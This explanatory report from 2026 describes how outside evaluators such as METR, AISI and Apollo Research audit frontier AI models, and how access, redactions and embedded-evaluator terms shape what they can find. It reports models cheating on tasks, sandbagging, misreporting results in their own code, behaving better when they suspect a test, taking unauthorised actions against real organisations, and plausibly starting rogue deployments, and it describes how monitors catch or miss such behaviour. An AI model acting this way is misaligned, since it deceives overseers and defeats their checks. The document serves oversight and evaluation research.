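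OpenAI gave METR somewhat more access for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026: the final version, a version without guardrails, and the model's raw reasoning. METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that it completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

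METR's estimate of the time horizon was about 11 hours if it counted attempts in which the model cheated as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three estimates reliable. An evaluator who missed the cheating would have reported the largest one, a serious false positive about the model's ability.

METR had already found many cases of cheating by GPT-5 when it used an AI model to review GPT-5's reasoning. Such a reviewer produces both false positives and false negatives. AISI revised its own cheating monitor several times to reduce false positives, then estimated how much cheating it missed by testing it on cases that people had found by hand. AISI still treats the monitor's counts as a lower bound.

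OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication. METR said the review led to no changes it considered problematic, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information.

### Experiments on access

If deeper access reduces errors, evaluators who have it should do better on problems with known answers. Goyal, Cen and Ho tested this on three auditing tasks in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). For each task, they trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as the auditor, and varied the probes' size, their level of access to the audited model and the number of queries they received.

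One task was to measure how differently a model treats two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with different amounts of bias. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest probes, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the bias is a difference between average outputs, which anyone with enough queries can measure from the outside.

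In another task, a dishonest developer answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen dishonest case higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Probes given only the model's final yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.5 no matter how many queries they had. Access to the model's raw score and all its layers raised the average AUROC by about 0.19.

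The last task, lie detection, used four public language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the training examples, an instruction told the model to deceive the user about facts it otherwise got right. The averages show how far extra examples can replace access:

| What the probe could see | 100 examples | 3,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Words and their probabilities only | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
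| The same, plus activations from one layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Access to one layer of activations helped slightly more than 2,900 extra examples did. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. For this task, these results support grey-box access over full white-box access, because the layer closest to the output gave nearly all of the benefit.

The probes did far worse on kinds of lies they had not seen in training, such as a model denying that it knows the answer to a harmful question. Even with full access and the most examples, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More examples often made these results worse, probably because the probes learned features specific to the lies they were trained on.

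Goyal and colleagues included honest cases, so false alarms lower the AUROC. They did not report a false-positive rate at a fixed threshold, which an auditor would need, but it can be roughly estimated from the AUROC if the scores of lies and honest replies follow bell curves of equal width. To catch 90% of lies, a probe with an AUROC of 0.99 would wrongly flag about 2% of honest replies, and one with 0.67 would flag about 75%. Among 10,000 replies that include 100 lies, both probes would catch 90 lies, but the first would raise about 220 false alarms and the second about 7,400.

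### Auditing games

In an earlier experiment, people did the searching. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward model, a second model that scores answers during training. For example, it learned to add chocolate to recipes that didn't call for it, because the reward model was said to favour chocolate. Four teams who did not know the objective then tried to discover it.

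Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model and failed. Goyal and colleagues cite the game as evidence that access is valuable, but the evidence is thin. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team that could only query the model. And because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, the result doesn't show which mattered more.

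The game measured only successful discoveries, because every team examined the same model, which had a hidden objective. To measure false positives, the researchers would have needed to give some teams an ordinary model and count how many reported a hidden objective anyway.

In December 2025, AISI published the results of a game that tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and another team tried to identify which ones did but could not do so reliably.

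The sandbagging models defeated black-box methods by convincingly imitating a weaker model. Methods that read activations looked more promising but were not dependable. Training a model on a correct example of the task consistently brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too. An evaluator who took any improvement as proof of sandbagging would therefore have accused some honest models. The game included only five models, too few to measure the rate of these false positives precisely.

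### When a model suspects a test

Sandbagging is useful to a model only if it can recognise a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that this ability, called evaluation awareness, makes black-box results increasingly unreliable. A deceptive model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. Evaluators can check the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but a model may recognise one without mentioning it.

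Models can suspect they are being tested without writing it down. Anthropic found unwritten signs of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview 6.5% of the time, against 0.8% for written ones. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, reports that in AISI's tests Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned its suspicion in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor recognised fewer tests but mentioned its suspicion more often.

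To learn whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour, evaluators have to change the suspicion and see whether the behaviour changes. Apollo Research did this with OpenAI's o3. When researchers removed passages about being tested from the model's reasoning, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in another set of runs, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. If o3 behaves in real use as it did with the passages removed, the original test understated its rate of covert misbehaviour by nearly half.

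Most outside evaluators don't have enough access to edit a model's reasoning, or to turn down the internal activity associated with suspicion as Anthropic has in its own tests. Apollo Research therefore asks companies to provide, as standard, raw reasoning, activations, versions with fewer safeguards and the ability to train the model further. Outsiders should generally get the access that internal testers had, including the ability to suppress evaluation awareness if the company can do so in its own tests. Apollo Research is an evaluator and would benefit from these rules, but the o3 result is a strong argument for them.

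The problem has grown since then. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). That figure doesn't show how often the model concluded that it was being tested, or how much its behaviour changed.

It would also help to know how often Mythos 5.2 flags real use as a possible test, which is its false-positive rate as a detector of tests. If it did so as often with customers as with evaluators, it would have little basis for treating the two groups differently. The danger is greatest when a model recognises most tests and rarely mistakes real work for one.

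peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect on behaviour using only prompts. In an environment designed to tempt models into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. After peralice added a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. For Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it tentative.

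Apollo Research's argument has a limit, since a black-box evaluator can make a model more suspicious simply by telling it about the test. Making a suspicious model believe that a test is real is much harder, and editing the model's reasoning or activations would help most with that.

Peralice also nearly dismissed a correct result. Fable 5.2 cheated so rarely on the wider set of tests, and described its work so convincingly, that the few flagged runs at first looked like errors by the automated grader. A closer reading showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

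Evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested, mainly casts doubt on reassuring results, because a finding of misbehavior still holds if the model suspected a test. AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out that the models behaved well because they suspected a test.

### Leaks, trade secrets and unreliable readings

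Companies have good reasons to limit access. Anyone who obtained a model's weights could run it without safeguards, and the developer could not take the copy back. Even without the weights, an outsider can learn something valuable about a model's design from the scores it calculates for possible next words. The model calculates tens of thousands of these scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers, and an outsider who collects the scores for many prompts can work out how long that list is. Evaluators with white-box access might recover some of the weights. Many evaluators work for several companies, so they could also take what they learn to a rival.

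Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks. Evaluators can send instructions to a model that stays on the developer's servers, or they can work in a secure room at the company. Temporary accounts and activity logs limit the damage one dishonest person could do. These measures take staff time, which is scarce just before a release, but Charnock and colleagues still consider AL2 "clearly within reach".

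That seems right for word probabilities and a layer or two of activations, which gave most of the benefit in the lie-detection experiment. The case for full white-box access is weaker because there is still only limited evidence that it improves results on closed models.

Black-box testing can also do harm if evaluators carelessly run a model without safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5, with its safeguards off and internet access on, took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of AISI's 43 test runs.

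Tools that read activations carry a different risk, because evaluators may trust them too much. The probes in Goyal and colleagues' experiment were almost perfect on familiar lies but poor on new ones. An evaluator who tested a probe only on familiar lies would expect a false alarm rate of 2% and might get 75%. In real use, evaluators have no labelled set of the lies a new model will tell, so they can't test a probe on those lies beforehand.

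cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, raises a related problem with such readings. Anthropic used tools that interpret activations to review its automated tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, an AI judge concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped one of the model's choices, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema found almost no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. White-box access had revealed a reason to doubt the tests without showing how to correct them.

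### AI Assurance Levels

Readers of a short public statement about an outside audit often can't tell how much access and time the auditors had. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that auditors would state alongside their conclusions. Charnock and colleagues' AL1 to AL3 describe only what evaluators get, while the AALs also cover the company's staff and decisions, and how much auditors must rely on the company's own claims.

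| Level | Length | Access | What it can detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Black-box, with limited company information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that need skilled prompting; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months | Grey-box, internal documents and staff interviews | Careless practices; cherry-picked test results | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
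| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large hidden training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and inspections of hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimated the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4. In January 2026, they called AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommended it as a minimum for all leading developers, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if companies and funders invested heavily.

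For the safety claims that companies publish, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most. An AAL-1 auditor largely accepts what the company says about its own tests, while an AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of them. An AAL-2 auditor could have rerun the test of Anthropic's nuclear classifier and counted the harmless conversations in which it raised no false alarms. The auditor would also check that the model they tested is the one customers use.

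Papers define black-box access differently. Brundage and colleagues include the scores for possible next words in AAL-1's black-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count them as grey-box. An auditor who reports "black-box access" should therefore list what the company supplied.

The assurance levels also lack error rates, so readers wouldn't know how often an AAL-1 audit misses a dangerous ability. Auditing games could provide an estimate. Researchers could give auditors a mix of ordinary models and models with planted abilities, with the access and time that a given level allows, and count the planted abilities they miss and the ordinary models they wrongly flag.

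## METR inside Anthropic: wide access and redacted evidence

METR, the nonprofit evaluator that caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its tests, spent much of 2026 studying how AI companies use their strongest models internally and how much those models speed up the companies' own research. No test of a finished model can answer these questions. The answers are in company records, and the companies decide who can see them.

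### A pilot with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR assessed each company at a fixed time, whether or not it was about to release a model. The question was whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any person's knowledge or permission. The work went in this order:

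1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning. It also shared non-public information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public details METR could publish.
4. METR wrote one public report on all four.

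METR concluded that the agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' countermeasures.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. That was an improvement on some earlier agreements and on the one for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, which still required OpenAI's approval. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response.

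However, any company could leave silently until it had approved the use of its non-public information. A company with alarming results would have had the most reason to leave, so the companies that stayed might look safer than the original group. Nothing suggests that a fifth company dropped out, but readers can't rule it out.

Readers also couldn't see every redaction. METR mentioned one only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, which it admitted was subjective, and the companies removed some supporting details without notice. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It said its need for good relations with them had influenced such choices, and most of these omissions would make a company look better.

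### What METR could tell with less access

METR also reviewed Anthropic's Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the danger its models pose. The February report rated the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research as very low, based partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate. The survey covered only 20 people, so each answer counted for five percentage points. Its questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

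METR still agreed with the conclusion, but it relied on its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report of Opus 4.6 automating an important field. It would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's evidence. An evaluator's agreement with a safety claim therefore doesn't show that it found the argument for the claim convincing.

In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model did too well for the tasks to show an upper limit on its abilities. METR called the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, and a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic supported this. METR said a more confident assessment would take more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

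In September, METR (2026) tried to judge whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research. It had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days and tested it on five tasks. Such tests show what a model can do when given a research problem, but they can't show how fast the company's models have been improving, or how much of the improvement came from AI, because many of the relevant models are never released.

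### The terms of October 2026

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access close to an employee's. The six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that they can publish their conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings.

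Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the company's reasons. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but some of the relevant information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show evaluators this information and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. It wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does. Anthropic had also promised stronger outside assessment in September, and had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

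The old terms still applied that month. On 20 October METR published a short review of another part of Anthropic's August Risk Report, about models that might act against their developers' intentions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review. The company removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. But readers who see only the published reviews can't know whether a veto has ever stopped one.

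| METR's work in 2026 | What METR had | What the companies could do to the publication |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, February–March | Internal models with raw reasoning, and non-public information | Redact non-public details, or leave silently before approving any |
| Test of Claude Opus 5.5, September | 10 business days with the model | Review and edit the text |
| Review of misalignment risks, October | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Veto or redact it |
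| Assessment of research speed, November | Eleven weeks with internal data and staff | Redact non-public details |

Under the terms of the November assessment, METR could also disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact evidence, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

### Eleven weeks of internal data

The first major result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, mostly before Anthropic announced the arrangement. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the project, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and they interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times. As usual, METR took no payment but received free tokens, which it used mostly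 to analyse data. Donations fund METR, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling the access "unprecedented". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Anthropic shared measurements from different stages of training, the computing power used in each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up research, and forecasts for a future model.

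*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR had eleven weeks, nearly three times the 20 business days in Charnock and colleagues' basic access package, and saw far more company information than most evaluators do. But it had less direct access to the newest models than a paying customer has to a released one, and had to use benchmark scores from Anthropic's records.

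### How METR arrived at "twice as fast"

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast these scores grew from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they have grown since. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year and implies an earlier rate of about 15, so the scores have recently grown about twice as fast.

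| Analysis | Recent growth compared with earlier growth |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval of the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval understates the real uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and leaves out the choice of models and the method of combining benchmarks. The method matters because the index depends on an assumption about how difficult the tasks are. A rise from 80% to 90% on a benchmark is a big advance only if the last questions are far harder than the rest. By changing the assumption about difficulty, METR got anywhere from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

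METR offered two explanations for why the figure fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

The baseline may also be too low. If the period before October 2025 was unusually slow for Anthropic, a return to normal would look like acceleration. If the normal rate were 20 points a year instead of 15, for example, the recent rate of 29 would be only about 1.5 times as fast. Many of the benchmarks are close to saturation, so they measure further improvement less well.

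METR's overall judgment drew on the withheld evidence as well as the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. A figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. This range reflects the evaluators' opinion rather than a statistical calculation, although Mowshowitz calls it a confidence interval. METR was unsure how far progress on well-specified tasks carries over to less tidy work.

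The cause is harder to establish than the speed. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but stressed that this was very uncertain. On a simple reading, 80% of a doubling means that without the extra help from AI, Anthropic would have moved about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest.

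In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Faster individual work may not speed up research by the same amount, since a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for a training run.

### What Anthropic removed

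Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa.

The reason for redacting is serious. If Anthropic has found a much more efficient way to train models, competitors could learn what to try next from a report on how well it works. An investigation into whether AI is advancing dangerously fast would then speed it up. Still, outsiders can't check whether each missing item would have helped a competitor. The redaction right also turned out to cover any non-public information in the report, which is much broader than "certain sensitive findings" suggests.

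It is hard to guess which way the redactions skew the public evidence. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors like fast progress. But evidence of very fast progress strengthens the case for regulating the company or slowing it down. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, so the redactions affected readers' ability to check those conclusions more than the conclusions themselves.

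METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more a developer gets from the same computing power through better methods) and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can use such a list to sort METR's conclusions by how far they can check them:

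| Question | Evidence in public | Evidence withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Are benchmark scores rising faster? | Scores over time, including some for unreleased models | Some of the detail behind them |
| Is Anthropic's research becoming more efficient? | Comments from staff | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| Will anything slow it down soon? | METR's general conclusion | Details of bottlenecks |
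| How good will the next models be? | None | Forecasts |

Mowshowitz reports that METR observed no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, and regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis. If METR had left the subject out, a reader might have assumed that it had never looked. The list shows that it did look, and that readers have to take METR's word for the conclusion. Anthropic's ledger of software vulnerabilities has no equivalent, because outsiders can't tell from the hashes which findings the company never entered.

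However, naming a piece of evidence doesn't show how strong it is. METR wrote that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what was redacted, and that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations. Both METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure what to make of it. This ambiguity makes the redactions a more serious problem, because competent evaluators are more likely to reach different conclusions from the same data.

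### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR read both the public and private versions of a safety claim in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). In the public version, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

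Using figures in the private version, METR worked out a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In METR's view, "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

The public sentence was true of the central estimate of 1.97, but that is only 1.5% below 2, and nobody can measure research speed that precisely. If the indicator had about as much error as METR's later benchmark estimate, there would have been roughly a 46% chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic believed its estimate ran high, which would lower this chance somewhat, but most people who read "not yet" would not think the odds were close to even.

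The number two matters because Anthropic's own safety policy uses it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold, which has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
- The acceleration is plausibly the result of AI automating research, and not of more computing power or other inputs.

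The threshold is meant as an early warning. If Anthropic had already crossed it in the summer, the statement in the public report was a false negative.

METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as the main assessment. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold by then.

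Anthropic had also begun to shift its public position, writing earlier that week in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report, judged that Anthropic had already crossed it. An outsider could not settle the disagreement, because the answer depends on which earlier period counts as the fastest and on how much of the acceleration came from AI, and Anthropic has withheld some of the evidence about AI's contribution.

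### What access corrected and what it left to trust

METR benefited most clearly from its access by comparing the two Risk Reports. The comparison showed that Anthropic's private view was closer to "about two" than its public wording suggested, which METR could not have learned from testing.

The scores of unreleased models also helped METR distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting speedup, a question that public data had left open. Suppose a company's scores normally rise by 15 points a year, and one unusually good model adds another 14 points at once. After a year the total rise is 29 points, the same as if the company had been progressing at 29 points a year throughout. Only later models can separate the two explanations. If the gain was a single jump, scores will rise by another 15 points the next year, but if the company has sped up, they will rise by 29.

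Mowshowitz notes that someone with only the public models could argue that the Mythos models brought a single jump and no other change. METR had scores for newer models that the public had never used, and those scores made a lasting acceleration more plausible.

Because METR published the scores, an outside reader, dprkay, could test this part of its argument. dprkay redrew the graph in several ways and found that a jump with Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fitted quite well. In that case, part of the 1.9 was a one-time gain. The analysis was quick and covered only a few models, but the redactions prevented outsiders from checking most of the other evidence in this way.

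It is less clear that the November assessment corrected the one from June. "Roughly on-trend" described a single model, and the trend may already have been steeper than in 2025. It is fairer to say that the June tests could not have answered the question, as METR said at the time. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they read their own expectations into ambiguous data.

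Six weeks before the assessment came out, Cotra (2026) proposed a standard for such work in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Outside scientists will usually have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but as far as possible they should be able to read the evidence and form their own view on difficult scientific questions, rather than trust the evaluators' judgment. Publishing the evidence also lets others see which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies. Cotra accepted that some redactions are unavoidable.

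The benchmark analysis comes close to this standard, but the 80% attributed to AI and the conclusion about bottlenecks do not. Nobody can repeat METR's assessment without Anthropic's permission, and METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. When Anthropic announced the arrangement, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that repeatable tests matter alongside access.

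Readers also have to trust Anthropic, because METR worked from the company's records. METR's interviews with staff offer some protection, since a false figure would have to be consistent with about fifteen conversations. But METR could not run the unreleased models to confirm their scores. Anthropic could provide a direct check by letting METR rerun even two or three of the benchmarks on one of those models, without having to publish anything about how it trained the model.

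Anthropic could also limit what METR investigated. The original plan included a check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped the check midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion. A company that has given up its veto over a report can still prevent an unwelcome finding by removing the topic from the review. METR disclosed the change, but readers still don't know how Anthropic divides its computing power.

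## Terms proposed for embedded evaluators

METR's arrangement with Anthropic followed a round of public promises. In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies called for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. The executives left most of the terms open, and over the next two months companies and evaluators negotiated what the assessors could see and publish.

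Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders had been testing models too late, mostly from outside the company and shortly before release. Its example is an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents took unauthorised actions against Hugging Face's systems. The problem arose long before the model reached the final version that outsiders usually test. Other risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where staff use a model.

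### What evaluators asked for

On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter to AI companies. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Staff of METR and of Transluce, a research lab that studies how AI models behave, also signed in a personal capacity, and both organisations stood to gain from such arrangements. The letter sets five minimum conditions:

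- Evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find.
- Each company should admit several evaluation organisations and let them explain where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and should be able to speak directly to the company's board.
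- Companies should not be able to punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, for example through lawsuits or by cutting off their funding.
- Evaluators should get the access of highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The signatories would let a company request redactions, but only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security. The exception for intellectual property could cover a lot. Anthropic gave the same kind of reason for removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about its research speed. The letter doesn't specify who decides whether an interest is critical.

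The signatories cite AEF-1 as an example of terms that could become standard. AEF-1 is the Forum's 19-page set of operating conditions for outside evaluations, and it includes a checklist on which evaluators declare their ties to the company. METR and Transluce were among the first to use it.

In their September paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues asked for continuous work inside the companies and detailed public reports at least every quarter. They wanted evaluators to cover, at a minimum, how a company monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models behave as intended.

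### What OpenAI offered

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table draws on Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
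| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks on site |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks | One training run in the first phase |
| Goodfire | The model's internal activity during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

METR has also reached a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitors, which are systems that watch for misbehaviour by AI agents.

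METR and Transluce will look for OpenAI's false negatives. METR's task explicitly includes failures that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed, and METR can choose what to search for within the training run. This could produce an outside estimate of recall on natural cases. Such estimates are rare in AI safety.

Suppose METR searches the run without looking at what the monitors flagged, and finds 30 cases of misbehaviour. It then checks the monitoring records and finds that OpenAI's monitors caught 20 of the 30, which suggests a recall of about 67%. If the monitors caught 40 real cases in total, the run probably contained about 60. Together, METR and the monitors would have found 50 of them, leaving about ten that neither found.

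Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It assumes that METR is no more likely to find the cases the monitors found than the ones they missed. But both would probably find the obvious cases, so the true recall would be lower than 67%. Even so, 67% would be a much better estimate than OpenAI could get by checking only what its monitors flagged.

The agreements fall short of the pledge OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. The assessors will get access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. Mowshowitz welcomed the work and the choice of partners but concluded that the agreements did not meet the pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers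 agreed.

OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord on independent evaluation. It may well do so, and OpenAI voluntarily let METR study its largest training run. But an assessor with a fixed scope can miss a problem just outside it. If METR notices something odd in the data from a second training run, it may need OpenAI's permission to investigate, while an employee with the right access could look without asking.

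### Anthropic and Faculty

Before announcing the METR arrangement, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, according to Stan (2026) in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Anthropic is paying the firm and acknowledged in its announcement that evaluation should not work this way, according to an earlier story by the same outlet.

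A fixed fee would not by itself break the open letter's conditions, which rule out only payment that depends on the findings. Financial auditors also take fees from the companies they audit. The condition on other business could be harder for Faculty to meet, because its parent, Accenture, is a large consultancy that helps companies adopt AI. If Accenture earns much more from selling services built on Claude than Faculty earns from evaluating it, a critical report could put that larger income at risk.

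### The dispute over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), published on 13 October, reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

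Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies were worried about trade secrets. An evaluator who learns how one company trains its models could take that knowledge to a rival. According to Stan's summary of the story, both companies still wanted strict control on 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. A week later, Anthropic announced that METR could publish without a veto.

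To prevent leaks, the negotiators discussed having company staff watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. An observer might stop an evaluator from copying files, but would also hinder the candid one-on-one conversations the open letter asks for. An engineer who thinks a safety test was careless may not want to explain why in front of a colleague. A ban on working at two companies is easier to defend if it applies to individuals. If it applied to whole organisations, METR could not have agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and few other groups have its experience.

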